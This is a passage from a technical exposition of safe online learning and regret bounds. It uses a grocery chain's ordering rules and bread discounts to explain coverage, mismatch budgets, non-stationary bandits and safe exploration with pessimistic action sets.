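where $P_0$ is the distribution before training and $\varepsilon_K$ limits the accumulated errors in the estimated success rates. Good policies then have a probability of at least $1/(1+\rho_K)$. If they start at 10%, with $\eta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon_K = 0.5$, they reach at least 69% after 20 steps and 99% after 40. But if the errors accumulate by $\gamma/2$ per step, the bound never improves.

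A policy that does well on training problems may still be far from the best for this month's product. Let $\kappa$ be the share of the good policies' probability that lies in this month's target class. The model's proposals also depend on the month's data and on earlier scores, so let $\tau$ be the most by which the probability of any set of policies can differ between the idealised distribution and the model's actual one. The coverage is then at least

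$$q = \max\left\{ \frac{\kappa}{1+\rho_K} - \tau,\ 0 \right\}.$$

With $\rho_K = 0.25$, $\kappa = 10\%$ and $\tau = 3\%$, coverage is 5%. Perfect training would raise it only to 7%, while a shift of 8% would reduce it to zero.

Huang and colleagues assume values for $\kappa$ and $\tau$ without measuring either. They also call the update formula a proxy, because the real algorithm adjusts the probabilities of small pieces of text rather than of whole policies. The theorem therefore does not cover the training they ran. The shift term is the weakest part of the analysis. The idealised distribution is the same for every product, but a language model is useful here largely because it can fit its rules to a particular product's data. The better it does this, the larger $\tau$ tends to be, so the formula can give zero coverage for a model that often proposes excellent rules.

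### What the experiments measured

Before training, the language model beat the best classical rule in 13 of the 30 simulated cases (43%), compared with 25 (83%) for InvEvolve. Training also helped on the 17 cases from industries absent from the training problems, where successes rose from 8 to 15. On the 30 supermarket histories, InvEvolve succeeded in 20 cases (67%), compared with 16 (53%) for a deep-learning method called E2E and 11 (37%) for a reinforcement-learning method called A3C. The four-case lead over E2E could easily be luck.

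More training did not always help. The success rate on the simulated cases stayed between 43% and 47% at first, rose to 62% and then 83%, and fell to 67% after about 40% more computation. Huang and colleagues suggest that overfitting caused the drop. They used the version that scored 83%, but the evidence that it was the best came from the same 30 cases that produced that score, so 83% probably overstates its success rate on new cases. The supermarket result does not have this problem.

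None of these rates measures the coverage, because they describe whole searches and the coverage concerns a single proposal. If all proposals had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 83% would mean a chance of about 3% per proposal with 60 proposals, or 16% with ten. The same rate could also come from a model that always succeeds on 25 products and never on another five, in which case the coverage that holds for every product is zero. A search also counts as a success if its rule beats the best classical one over the next 30 days, but that rule may still be far from the best certifiable one. And a search can propose an excellent rule and still count as a failure, if the safety test rejects that rule or another rule has a higher upper bound.

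The rates are even less useful for estimating cumulative shortfall, because each case covers only one 30-day window and the best certifiable policy's cost is unknown. Huang and colleagues report average savings of 15.9% on the simulated cases and 9.2% on the supermarket ones, but these averages include only the successes. If the ten unsuccessful supermarket rules cost 18.4% more than the best classical rule on average, the average saving over all 30 supermarket cases would be zero.

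### Bandits with very many arms

Bandit researchers study a similar search problem, in which there are too many options, or arms, to try them all. *Bandits with many optimal arms* (de Heide, Cheshire and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that draws arms at random from a large reservoir. A share $p^*$ of the arms are optimal, and the rest are worse by at least $\Delta$ per round. With $p^* = 5\%$, a learner that draws $1/p^* = 20$ arms has a 36% chance of missing every optimal one. If it misses them all, it loses at least $\Delta$ in every round, so its expected regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

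Drawing about $\ln T / p^*$ arms reduces the chance of a miss to about $1/T$. For 1,000 rounds that means 138 arms. A standard algorithm run on so many arms would have regret of order $(\log T)^2/(p^*\Delta)$. But the sample typically contains many optimal arms, so the learner can discard a few of them by mistake and still have others to play. De Heide and colleagues use this to reduce the regret to order $\log T \log(1/\Delta)/(p^*\Delta)$, which is within a factor of $\log(1/\Delta)$ of the best possible. The arms never change and the learner keeps all those it has drawn, so one successful search is enough for the whole horizon. The setting has no safety requirement, and the learner can discover that an arm is bad only by playing it.

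The right number of draws depends on the share $p^*$, which the learner may not know. De Heide and colleagues prove that no algorithm can adapt to it. If an algorithm has near-optimal regret for one value of $p^*$, its regret must be at least $\Delta\sqrt{T}/4$ on some problem where $p^*$ is sufficiently smaller, provided the horizon is long enough. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms*, similarly conclude that near-optimal regret on a finite set of arms requires knowing roughly how many arms are optimal. They draw enough arms to keep the probability of a miss below $1/(2T)$, so misses add at most half a unit to expected regret.

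The grocery chain has the same difficulty. If it makes 107 proposals a month because it believes its coverage is 5%, but the true figure is 1%, its searches can fail in 34% of months instead of 0.4%. It can count how many proposals pass the safety test, but not how many come close to the best certifiable rule, because it doesn't know how good that rule is.

Ji and colleagues also show that any algorithm that achieves their bound on expected regret must, with a probability that does not vanish, have regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. This holds even when nearly all arms are optimal and the expected regret is far lower.

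### Optimisers that are only approximately right

When a policy has continuous settings, such as a target and a cap, finding the one with the highest upper bound requires a search. If the chain's optimiser returns a policy whose upper bound is within $\epsilon$ of the highest, the period's bound grows by $\epsilon$. An error of \$20 every month adds \$1,200 to the bound over five years, and it keeps adding \$20 a month even if the radius and the mismatch budget shrink to zero. A constant tolerance has the same effect. If the error instead falls as $20/\sqrt{t}$, it adds at most \$310 over five years.

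Some optimisers guarantee only a ratio. Kakade, Kalai and Ligett (2007), in *Playing Games with Approximation Algorithms*, give the example of a delivery company that must plan each day's route before it knows the traffic. Finding the fastest route is computationally hard even with the traffic known, but an approximation algorithm can return one that takes at most $\alpha$ times as long. They therefore measure the *$\alpha$-regret*,

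$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_t, w_t) \ -\ \alpha \min_{s}\, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s, w_t),$$

where $c(s, w_t)$ is the cost of decision $s$ under the conditions $w_t$ on day $t$. Their method turns any such approximation algorithm into one for the repeated problem, with expected $\alpha$-regret of order $\alpha n/\sqrt{T}$, where $n$ is the number of separate costs that make up the conditions, such as the travel time on each street.

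This average tends to zero, but only because the benchmark is weaker. Suppose $\alpha = 1.5$ and the best fixed route takes 100 minutes a day on average. A company that takes 150 minutes every day has zero $\alpha$-regret, yet it takes 50 minutes a day longer than the best route, so its ordinary regret grows linearly. Kakade and colleagues note that if no efficient algorithm can beat the ratio $\alpha$ when the conditions are known, an efficient method cannot be expected to do better in the repeated problem. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design* (2016) makes the same distinction for problems of maximising a payoff. Sublinear regret needs an optimiser with a small additive error. If the optimiser guarantees only a constant fraction of the best payoff, the regret guarantee holds only against that fraction.

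The decision maker can avoid linear growth in regret if the optimiser can improve with more computation. *Bayesian Optimization with Inexact Acquisition* (Kim, Liu and Chen, 2025) studies a method that fits a statistical model to past trials and uses it to choose the next one, for example by the highest upper bound. It proves that regret stays sublinear if the accumulated error of this inner search grows slowly enough. Checking randomly chosen points in each round is sufficient if their number grows in proportion to the round number $t$. For one version of the method, earlier theory required the number to grow like $t^{2d}$ with $d$ settings. With three settings, round 100 would need about $10^{12}$ points under the earlier theory, but only some fixed multiple of 100 under the new result.

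Their result relies on smoothness, which makes points near the best one almost as good. Ordering rules written by a language model aren't guaranteed to have this property, and coverage may fall quickly as the tolerance shrinks. Suppose coverage is 5% at a tolerance of \$20 and falls in proportion to the tolerance. To shrink the tolerance to $20/\sqrt{t}$ dollars in month $t$ and keep the failure probability below $1/\sqrt{t}$, the chain would need about 320 proposals in month 60 and 2,200 in month 1,000.

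## When past data stop matching the next period

Replay measures what a policy would have saved on past demand, but next month's demand may differ. Suppose a new ordering rule saves a shop \$100 in a month when no rival runs a promotion and loses \$300 in a month when one does. Promotions affected 10% of the shop-months in the chain's records, so the rule's replay gain is \$60 per shop-month. If they affect 25% of the shops next month, its expected saving is zero. More records from the same period would only make the \$60 estimate more precise.

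Huang and colleagues cover this risk with the mismatch budget. A *gain function* $f$ gives the saving of one policy over another on a single demand record. Let $\mathfrak{F}_t$ be a class that contains the gain functions of all the comparisons the system makes. The budget is the largest difference in expected gain between the demand in use and the demand in the records:

$$\xi_t = \sup_{f \in \mathfrak{F}_t} \bigl| \mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{replay}}[f] \bigr|.$$

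The budget depends on the class. For the rule above, the difference is \$60. If the class contained every function with values between −\$1,000 and \$1,000, the budget would be \$300, because 15% of the shop-months change type and each change could move the gain by up to \$2,000. A narrower class gives a smaller budget, but the class must still include rules that the language model has not yet written. Each gain is a comparison of two policies, so changes that affect both equally cancel out. A rent increase that adds \$200 to the cost of every rule creates no mismatch.

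### A higher hurdle and a looser bound

The budget raises the hurdle for the certifiable class, $2r_t + \xi_t$, and adds $2\xi_t$ to the bound on each period's shortfall.

At \$40, the budget adds \$80 a month to the bound, or \$4,800 over five years and \$9,600 over ten. This amount grows linearly with time, however many records the chain has, unless the drift fades. If the budget in month $t$ were $40/\sqrt{t}$ dollars, it would add about \$1,130 over five years and \$1,640 over ten, but this requires demand to change less and less over time.

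### How many months of records to use

The chain can choose how far back its records go. Recent records resemble next month more closely, while a longer history gives a smaller radius. Let $a$ be the radius with one period of records, so that $w$ periods give a radius of $a/\sqrt{w}$. If no policy's gain changes by more than $v$ per period, the oldest records are off by at most $vw$, and a budget of $vw$ is large enough. The chain should then minimise

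$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{w}} + vw.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $a/(2w^{3/2}) = v$, so the best window is

$$w^* = \left(\frac{a}{2v}\right)^{2/3}, \qquad \text{with a minimum of about } 1.89\, a^{2/3} v^{1/3}.$$

At this point the radius is exactly twice the budget.

For the grocery chain, $a$ is \$328. Its budget of \$40 for six months of records corresponds to a drift of \$6.67 a month. The radius and the budget add twice their sum to the month's bound, and the last column of the table shows this amount. All amounts are in dollars.

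| Months of records | Radius | Budget | Added to the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 328 | 7 | 669 |
| 3 | 189 | 20 | 419 |
| 6 | 134 | 40 | 348 |
| 8 | 116 | 53 | 339 |
| 12 | 95 | 80 | 349 |
| 24 | 67 | 160 | 454 |
| 60 | 42 | 400 | 885 |

The formula gives 8.5 months. Any window from six to twelve months is nearly as good, so the chain needs only a rough estimate of the drift. Keeping all five years of records is worse than keeping a single month. The earlier estimate that keeping every record would lower the five-year bound to about \$13,500 assumed that the budget stayed at \$40.

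The window that gives the lowest bound is shorter than the one that makes the test easiest to pass. The hurdle $2a/\sqrt{w} + vw$ is lowest when the chain uses a window of $(a/v)^{2/3}$ periods, or about 13 months. The hurdle is then \$269, compared with \$285 at eight months and \$308 at six.

Now let $V = vT$ be the total drift over the horizon. At the best window, the radius and the budget together add

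$$2 \cdot 1.89\, a^{2/3} v^{1/3}\, T \ \approx\ 3.78\, a^{2/3}\, V^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}.$$

The chain drifts by a total of \$400 over 60 months, which gives a cumulative figure of about \$20,300. If the same \$400 were spread over 480 months, the best window would be about 34 months and the cumulative figure about \$81,200, so the monthly average would halve. If the drift continued at \$6.67 a month for all 480 months, the cumulative figure would be about \$162,400 and the monthly average would not fall.

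### Variation budgets

The same growth rate appears in bandit problems with changing rewards. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limit the total change in the arms' average rewards. If $\mu_t^k$ is the average reward of arm $k$ in round $t$, they require

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_k \bigl| \mu_{t+1}^k - \mu_t^k \bigr| \ \le\ V_T,$$

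and call $V_T$ the *variation budget*. The change may be gradual or come in jumps. Their benchmark is the best arm of each round. With $K$ arms, they prove that every method has worst-case regret of at least order $(KV_T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, and they give a method that matches this up to a logarithmic factor in $K$. If $V_T$ grows in proportion to $T$, so does the regret. Even a constant variation budget leads to growth like $T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ when nothing changes.

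The proof divides the horizon into batches of $\Delta$ rounds. In each batch, one arm, chosen afresh at random, has mean reward ½ + $\varepsilon$, and the others have mean reward ½. If $\varepsilon$ is about $1/\sqrt{\Delta}$, no learner can reliably identify the good arm before the batch ends, so it loses about $\varepsilon T$ overall. The mean rewards change by about $\varepsilon T/\Delta$ in total. Setting this equal to $V_T$ gives $\Delta = (T/V_T)^{2/3}$ and a loss of order $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, ignoring the dependence on $K$.

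Replay would not avoid this loss. Although it would give the learner a noisy reward for every arm in every round, $\Delta$ observations of each arm are still too few to detect a gap of $1/\sqrt{\Delta}$. A safety requirement does not remove the difficulty either, because every arm in the example is safe if the reference's reward is ½.

A learner can reduce the influence of old data by restarting at fixed intervals, using a sliding window, or giving old observations less weight. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that all three methods achieve the best possible growth rate. Choosing the interval or the weights requires some knowledge of the variation budget. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) proves that no single method can match, for every budget, the rates possible when the learner knows the budget. Even with noiseless rewards,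 the loss from not knowing it can be of order $(T/A)^{1/4}$, where $A$ is the number of arms.

A limit on total variation is enough to bound the regret but not to make every period safe. A single jump affects the estimates for only $w$ periods, until the older records leave the window. The drift errors over the horizon therefore add up to at most $wV$, no matter when the jumps occur. But suppose the chain uses eight months of records with a budget of \$53, and all \$400 of drift occurs in one month. A rule that barely passed the test could then lose up to \$347 per shop. If the chain knows only that the total drift is at most \$400, and can't tell how much has already happened, it has to set the budget at \$400 every month. This adds \$800 a month to the bound, which then grows linearly even though the total drift is fixed.

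### Estimating the budget

The chain doesn't know $\xi_t$ when it decides, because it hasn't yet seen next month's demand. Huang and colleagues estimate it from past errors. For each earlier period, they compare a policy's average gain on the records available at the time with its average gain in the window that followed. The absolute difference is the *discrepancy*.

The simplest estimator pools the discrepancies from recent periods and takes a high quantile, such as the 95th percentile. It ignores anything unusual about the coming month. A second estimator uses quantile regression to predict a high quantile of the discrepancy from signs of a shift. For the supermarket products, these signs include changes in the average and spread of demand, the share of days without sales, discounts, displays and holidays. The regression can be fitted to what happened in past periods, but for the coming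 month it has to use substitutes known in advance, such as a calendar of planned discounts.

The last estimator measures the distance between two distributions directly. It converts each demand record into a list of numbers and compares the records with a stand-in for next month's demand. This estimator is the closest to the definition of $\xi_t$, but the user has to choose the conversion, the class of functions and the stand-in. Huang and colleagues recommend using the larger of the first two estimates, and do so for the supermarket data.

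A high quantile is weaker than the upper limit that Theorem 3 requires. If the mismatch exceeds the estimated budget in 5% of months, the chain should expect about three such months in five years. To keep the probability of having any such month in those five years at 5%, it would need a quantile that is exceeded in only one month in 1,200, and estimating that directly would take at least a century of monthly data. Testing more policies each month doesn't solve the problem, because all their discrepancies depend on the same month's demand.

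The estimates can also be too high, because a discrepancy includes sampling error as well as drift. Suppose gains in different shops are independent and have a standard deviation of \$300. With 1,200 replay records and 200 shops in the following month, the discrepancy would exceed \$45 about 5% of the time even if demand never changed. A budget based on the 95th percentile would therefore stay near \$45, and its contribution to the bound would grow linearly even without drift.

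### Shifts without precedent

All the estimators use data from before the decision, so they produce the same estimate for any two futures with the same past. Suppose a rule that keeps less reserve stock saves \$250 in ordinary months but loses \$900 in a month of panic buying, and the records contain no panic buying. With a radius of \$134, the rule's lower bound is about \$116, so it passes the test at a budget of \$40. If panic buying starts next month, the mismatch is \$1,150. The past discrepancies include nothing similar, the regression has no examples of panic buying to learn from, and the stand-in for next month's demand resembles ordinary months. A budget of \$1,150 would have protected the chain, but no rule could pass that test, because gains cannot exceed \$1,000.

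To rule out such a shift, the chain needs an assumption from outside the records, such as a limit on how much demand can change in a month. Huang and colleagues describe the estimated budget as a conservative safety margin.

If the chain uses an estimate $\hat\xi_t$ that is below the true $\xi_t$, a policy that passes satisfies only

$$V_t(d_t) \ \ge\ L_t(d_t) - \xi_t \ \ge\ \hat\xi_t - \xi_t.$$

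It can therefore do worse than the reference by up to the amount of the underestimate. The failure probability $\delta_t$ doesn't cover this error, since every confidence interval may be correct for the past. But a policy that passes by a wide margin can tolerate more drift than the budget allows for. The weekend rule stays safe unless the mismatch exceeds its lower bound of \$266, while the cap on order size stays safe only up to \$196. When the radii differ, choosing the policy with the highest upper bound ignores this difference in margin.

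Recurring shifts are easier to handle. The chain can test a December rule on past Decembers, but it gets only one month of suitable records a year. Five Decembers give a radius of \$147, and the oldest of them is five years old. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) notes a similar limit for methods that treat outside conditions as part of the input. Those methods are guaranteed to find the best action only if each condition recurs frequently, which is impractical when conditions keep changing.

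### Staying safe while the limit moves

Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, prove that a learner can avoid every violation if the safety limit moves slowly. Let $f_t(x)$ be the loss from action $x$ in round $t$, and call the action safe if $g_t(x) \le 0$. After each round, the learner sees both functions exactly, including their values at actions it did not take. For every action, the value of $g_t$ changes by at most a known amount $\delta$ between rounds. (This $\delta$ is a distance, not a failure probability.)

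Their simplest algorithm finds the action that would have been best in the previous round under a tighter limit, $g_{t-1}(x) + \delta \le 0$. This action is safe in the new round because

$$g_t(x_t) \ \le\ g_{t-1}(x_t) + \delta \ \le\ 0.$$

The margin $\delta$ serves the same purpose here as $\xi_t$ in InvEvolve's test. The proof also requires a known safe starting action, convex losses and limits, and some action in every round that is inside the limit by at least a fixed margin.

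Regret is measured against the best safe action in each round. Let $V_f$ and $V_g$ be upper bounds on the total variation of the losses and of the safety function over $T$ rounds. If the losses are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards at no less than some fixed rate, the regret is of order $\sqrt{(V_f+V_g)T}$. For losses that are only convex, it is of order $(V_f+V_g)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. A more practical algorithm replaces the full constrained problem with a penalty for approaching the safety limit, which it raises quickly when the action gets too close and lowers slowly otherwise. It achieves the same rate for strongly convex losses, but its bound for other convex losses is of order $(V_f+V_g)^{1/7}T^{6/7}$.

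Since $V_g = \delta T$, these bounds are sublinear only if $\delta$ shrinks as the horizon grows. With constant losses and $\delta = 0.01$, the first bound is proportional to $0.1T$ at any horizon. Hamoud and colleagues also point out that a large, abrupt change may make it impossible to guarantee safety.

The total violation also depends on the feedback the learner receives. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* shows that if the learner sees the constraint only with noise of size $\sigma$ and has no safety margin, any method that guarantees regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ must, in the worst case, exceed the limit by a total of order $\sigma\sqrt{T\log T}$. This is true even if the constraint never changes and the learner knows an action exactly on the limit.

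If the learner knows the safe set before it acts, it can stay safe without a limit on how fast the set moves. *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (2026) studies a network that must meet a deadline for fresh data in every time slot. Its algorithm always chooses from the current safe set, even if no single action is safe throughout. The comparison is with any sequence of safe actions, and the regret depends on its *path length* $P_T$, the total distance the sequence moves. With $R$ for the size of the action space and $G$ for the largest slope of the loss, the bound is

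$$RG\sqrt{T} + G\sqrt{T}\,P_T.$$

With $R = G = 1$, $T = 10{,}000$ and $P_T = 50$, the bound is 5,100. Its general form allows any step size, and a learner that knew the path length $P_T$ in advance could choose a step size that lowers the bound to about 1,005.

### Weaker safety, with less feedback

Much of the work on changing constraints limits only the total violation. *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) explains that requiring safety in every round may be too restrictive, or impossible if some rounds have no safe action.

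Si Salem (2026), in *Bandits in Flux*, considers a learner that sees only the cost and constraint value of the action it takes, while both may vary from round to round. The benchmark is the best safe mixture of actions in each round, and some fixed mixture must be inside the limit by a constant margin in all rounds. With $V_T$ now measuring the total change in costs, the regret is of order

$$\min\bigl\{ \sqrt{P_T T},\ V_T^{1/3} T^{2/3} \bigr\},$$

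up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound. The sum of the constraint values is of order $\sqrt{T}$, but safe rounds can offset unsafe ones. The learner needs to know $P_T$ and $V_T$ to achieve this regret. Without them, the bound rises to $\min\{\sqrt{P_T}\,T^{2/3},\ V_T^{1/3}T^{7/9}\}$.

The two measures can be very different. If all the rules' losses rise and fall by the same amount, $V_T$ grows but the best rule stays the same, so $P_T$ is zero. If two rules are almost equally good and tiny changes keep reversing their order, $P_T$ grows quickly while $V_T$ stays small.

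*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* uses another measure, the *corruption* $C$, which is the total distance between each round's average constraint values and the fixed set of values that fits them best. The losses may change arbitrarily, and regret is measured against the best fixed mixture of actions that meets the constraints over the whole horizon. Safe rounds do not offset unsafe ones in the total violation. If the learner sees the losses and constraint values of all actions, both the regret and the total violation are of order $\sqrt{T} + C$. If it sees only those of the actions it takes, the violation bound stays the same but the regret bound rises to $\sqrt{T} + C\sqrt{T}$, which is sublinear only when $C$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$.

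Corruption stays small when disturbances are brief. If an action's constraint value is off by 1 in ten rounds and otherwise constant, $C$ is 10 at any horizon. But if the value moves permanently from −0.5 to 0.5 halfway through, no fixed value fits both halves. $C$ is then $T/2$, although the total variation is only 1, and the bounds guarantee nothing useful. A learner with a sliding window would recover once the old records had left the window, but it might break the limit in the meantime.

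## Learning what is safe only from what is deployed

The grocery chain can replay an ordering rule on recorded demand because the rule hardly affects what customers want to buy, but it can't do this for a discount. No record shows how customers would have responded to a price the chain never offered, so the chain can find out whether a discount is safe only by offering it or a similar one. Since each trial must also be safe, the chain has to try discounts it can already prove safe and use the results to prove that others are safe.

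Suppose the chain sets a bread discount every day, so a period is now a day. Each percentage point adds \$1 to a shop's daily profit, up to 25%, the largest discount the chain would consider. Each point also lengthens the checkout queue by $f$ minutes, where $f$ is unknown to the chain. The owners allow at most 5 extra minutes. The chain knows that discounts of up to 5% are safe, which means $f$ is at most 1. In fact $f$ is 0.25, so the best safe discount is 20%. At the end of each day, the chain gets a noisy measurement of the extra queueing time.

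The measurement concerns only the discount the chain used that day. In some problems, the learner gets much more information. In *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization*, the learner sees the whole constraint function after each round, as when a network controller reveals the channel gains and the available bandwidth. This tells the learner about actions it has never tried, so it does not need to explore.

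### Optimistic and pessimistic sets

After a few days, the measurements might narrow the plausible values of $f$ to between 0.2 and 0.5. Discounts up to 25% are safe if $f$ is 0.2, but only those up to 10% are safe if $f$ is 0.5. The *optimistic set* contains the actions safe under at least one plausible value, here all discounts up to 25%. The *pessimistic set* contains the actions safe under every plausible value, here only those up to 10%.

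Sridharan and Yoo define the sets for constraints of any form. An action $a$ is safe if $f^*(a) \le 0$, where $f^*$ is an unknown function. Let $\mathcal{F}_t$ be the set of functions that are still plausible in round $t$. Then

$$O_t = \Bigl\{a : \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_t} f(a) \le 0\Bigr\}, \qquad P_t = \Bigl\{a : \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_t} f(a) \le 0\Bigr\}.$$

If $\mathcal{F}_t$ contains $f^*$, every action in $P_t$ is safe and every safe action is in $O_t$.

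The learner has to play from $P_t$ to be safe, but the best safe action may still be outside it. Always playing the most profitable action in $P_t$ can also stop the learner from learning more. Suppose the chain could discount milk as well, and the most profitable combination it can prove safe has no milk discount. It would never find out how milk discounts affect the queue, even if a large discount were safe and far more profitable.

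### Converting a desired action into a safe one

The algorithm of Sridharan and Yoo first chooses an action from the optimistic set and then converts it into one from the pessimistic set. It uses two existing methods as components. An online regression method predicts the constraint value of each action played, with a total squared error of at most $\text{Reg}_{\text{OR}}$. An online learning method receives a set of allowed actions in each round, and its regret is at most $\text{Reg}_{\text{OL}}$ against the best action that is allowed in every round. The learner sees the losses of all actions after each round but measures the constraint only for the action it played. Each round has five steps:

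1. Keep in $\mathcal{F}_t$ the functions whose values at past actions are close to the regression method's predictions. The sum of the squared differences may be at most $\text{Reg}_{\text{OR}}$.
2. Compute $O_t$ and $P_t$.
3. Get a desired action $\tilde a_t$ from the online learning method, with $O_t$ as the set of allowed actions.
4. Convert $\tilde a_t$ into an action $a_t$ in $P_t$.
5. Play $a_t$, observe the losses and the constraint measurement, and update both methods.

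The regression guarantee ensures that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $f^*$ is in $\mathcal{F}_t$ in every round, so every action the learner plays is safe.

For the regret, let $a^*$ be the best fixed safe action and $\ell_t$ the loss in round $t$. Then

$$\ell_t(a_t) - \ell_t(a^*) = \bigl[\ell_t(a_t) - \ell_t(\tilde a_t)\bigr] + \bigl[\ell_t(\tilde a_t) - \ell_t(a^*)\bigr].$$

The second bracket adds up to at most $\text{Reg}_{\text{OL}}$, because $a^*$ belongs to every optimistic set. The first bracket is the cost of the conversion. To bound it, let the *width* $w_t(a)$ be the largest difference between the values that two functions in $\mathcal{F}_t$ give for action $a$. Let the *conversion factor* $\kappa$ be a number such that the conversion never costs more than $\kappa\, w_t(a_t)$. Up to a term of order $\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)}$ for random choices, the regret is then at most

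$$\kappa \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t(a_t) + \text{Reg}_{\text{OL}}.$$

A finite $\kappa$ means that a round can add much regret only if the learner is still uncertain about the action it plays. The measurement from that round then reduces the uncertainty. If the learner already knew the constraint value of every action in $P_t$ but still couldn't reach a better action, no finite $\kappa$ would exist. Sridharan and Yoo prove that regret must grow linearly when no conversion can avoid this problem.

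The paper proves that a suitable online learning method exists for a wide range of problems, but constructs one only for linear losses. The best value of $\kappa$ is unknown in advance, but the learner can use a bandit algorithm to choose among 1, 2, 4 and so on up to $\sqrt{T}$, which adds regret of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$.

### How much uncertainty can accumulate

The sum of the widths depends on how often a learner's earlier measurements can leave the value of a new action uncertain. The *eluder dimension* measures this. An action is *$\epsilon$-dependent* on earlier actions if any two candidate functions whose squared differences on the earlier actions sum to at most $\epsilon^2$ also differ by at most $\epsilon$ on the new one. The eluder dimension $\mathcal{E}(\epsilon)$ is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for some $\epsilon' \ge \epsilon$, no action is $\epsilon'$-dependent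 on the actions before it.

If the constraint values of 100 actions are unrelated, measuring some of them doesn't help predict the others, and the dimension is about 100. If the constraint is linear in $d$ features, measurements in $d$ different directions largely determine the rest, and the dimension is of order $d\log(1/\epsilon)$. For a finite list of candidate functions, the dimension is less than the number of candidates.

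Sridharan and Yoo prove that the width can exceed $\epsilon$ in at most

$$\left(\frac{4\,\text{Reg}_{\text{OR}}}{\epsilon^2} + 1\right)\mathcal{E}(\epsilon)$$

rounds. Each large width means that two plausible functions still disagree about the action. But both functions must fit the earlier measurements, which limits how often such an action can depend on what the learner has already tried. Adding up the rounds by the size of their widths gives

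$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t(a_t) \ \le\ \inf_{\alpha > 0}\left\{ \alpha T + \frac{20\,\text{Reg}_{\text{OR}}\,\mathcal{E}(\alpha)}{\alpha} \right\}.$$

The first term covers rounds with a width of at most $\alpha$, and the second covers the rest. If $\text{Reg}_{\text{OR}} = 10$ and the eluder dimension is 5 at every scale, the bound is smallest at $\alpha = \sqrt{1000/T}$, where it is about $63\sqrt{T}$. Over a million rounds, the average width is at most about 0.063.

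The constants matter over shorter horizons. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so no learner can lose more than 1 per round. With a conversion factor of 5, the uncertainty term alone exceeds that limit until round 100,000.

### Shrinking towards the safe origin

For linear constraints, the conversion is simple. Suppose an action is a vector $a$ with $d$ entries and is safe if $\langle f^*, a\rangle \le b$, where the learner knows $b$ but not $f^*$. The learner also knows that every action of length at most $b$ is safe, so $f^*$ has length at most 1. The origin has a constraint value of 0, so its *safety gap*, the distance between a known safe action's constraint value and the limit, is $b$.

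Take a desired action $\tilde a$ from the optimistic set, and let $w$ be the width there. Some plausible $f$ gives $\langle f, \tilde a\rangle \le b$, so every plausible $f$ gives at most $b + w$. Multiplying $\tilde a$ by a factor $\gamma$ multiplies all these values by $\gamma$. With

$$\gamma = \frac{b}{b+w},$$

every plausible value is at most $b$, so the data prove that $\gamma\tilde a$ is safe. The algorithm uses the largest factor, up to 1, that keeps the action in the pessimistic set, and this is at least $b/(b+w)$.

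Suppose that no action is longer than $D_a$ and that moving an action by one unit changes its loss by at most $D_\ell$. Shrinking $\tilde a$ then costs at most $D_\ell D_a (1-\gamma)$. The width at the shrunken action is $\gamma w$, so the cost per unit of width is at most

$$\frac{D_\ell D_a (1-\gamma)}{\gamma w} = \frac{D_\ell D_a}{w}\left(\frac{1}{\gamma} - 1\right) \le \frac{D_\ell D_a}{b}.$$

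This is a valid conversion factor because the shrunken action points in the same direction as the desired one, so measuring the shrunken action also gives information about the desired one.

In the bread example, $D_\ell$ is \$1 per point, $D_a$ is 25 points and $b$ is 5 minutes, so $\kappa$ is \$5 per minute. When $f$ could be anything from 0.2 to 0.5, the desired discount is 25% and the width at that discount is 7.5 minutes. The factor is $5/12.5 = 0.4$, so the chain offers a 10% discount. The table shows how the loss falls as the range of $f$ narrows.

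| Plausible values of $f$ | Desired discount | Discount offered | Width there (minutes) | Loss against the desired discount | Limit on that loss | Shortfall against 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 25% | 5% | 5.00 | \$20.00 | \$25.00 | \$15.00 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 25% | 10% | 3.00 | \$15.00 | \$15.00 | \$10.00 |
| 0.24 to 0.26 | 20.8% | 19.2% | 0.38 | \$1.60 | \$1.92 | \$0.77 |
| 0.249 to 0.251 | 20.1% | 19.9% | 0.04 | \$0.16 | \$0.20 | \$0.08 |

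If the daily measurements have a standard deviation of 2 minutes, the chain allows two standard errors on each side, and the discount changes little from day to day, then the width on day $t$ is roughly $8/\sqrt{t}$ minutes. Over $T$ days, the widths add up to at most $16\sqrt{T}$ minutes, and the shortfall is at most $80\sqrt{T}$ dollars. For 400 days, this gives at most \$1,600 per shop, compared with \$6,000 for staying at 5%.

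With $d$ features, both $\text{Reg}_{\text{OR}}$ and the eluder dimension are of order $d$, ignoring logarithms, so the sum of the widths is of order $d\sqrt{T}$. For linear losses, the regret of the underlying learner is only of order $\sqrt{T}$. Sridharan and Yoo therefore obtain a total regret of order

$$\frac{d}{b}\sqrt{T}\,\log\frac{T}{d\delta}.$$

Halving the safety gap doubles this bound. If the only known safe action is the origin and the limit is zero, measurements there contain no information about $f^*$, so the learner can never leave the origin. With $m$ linear constraints, each with its own measurement, the bound is $m$ times as large.

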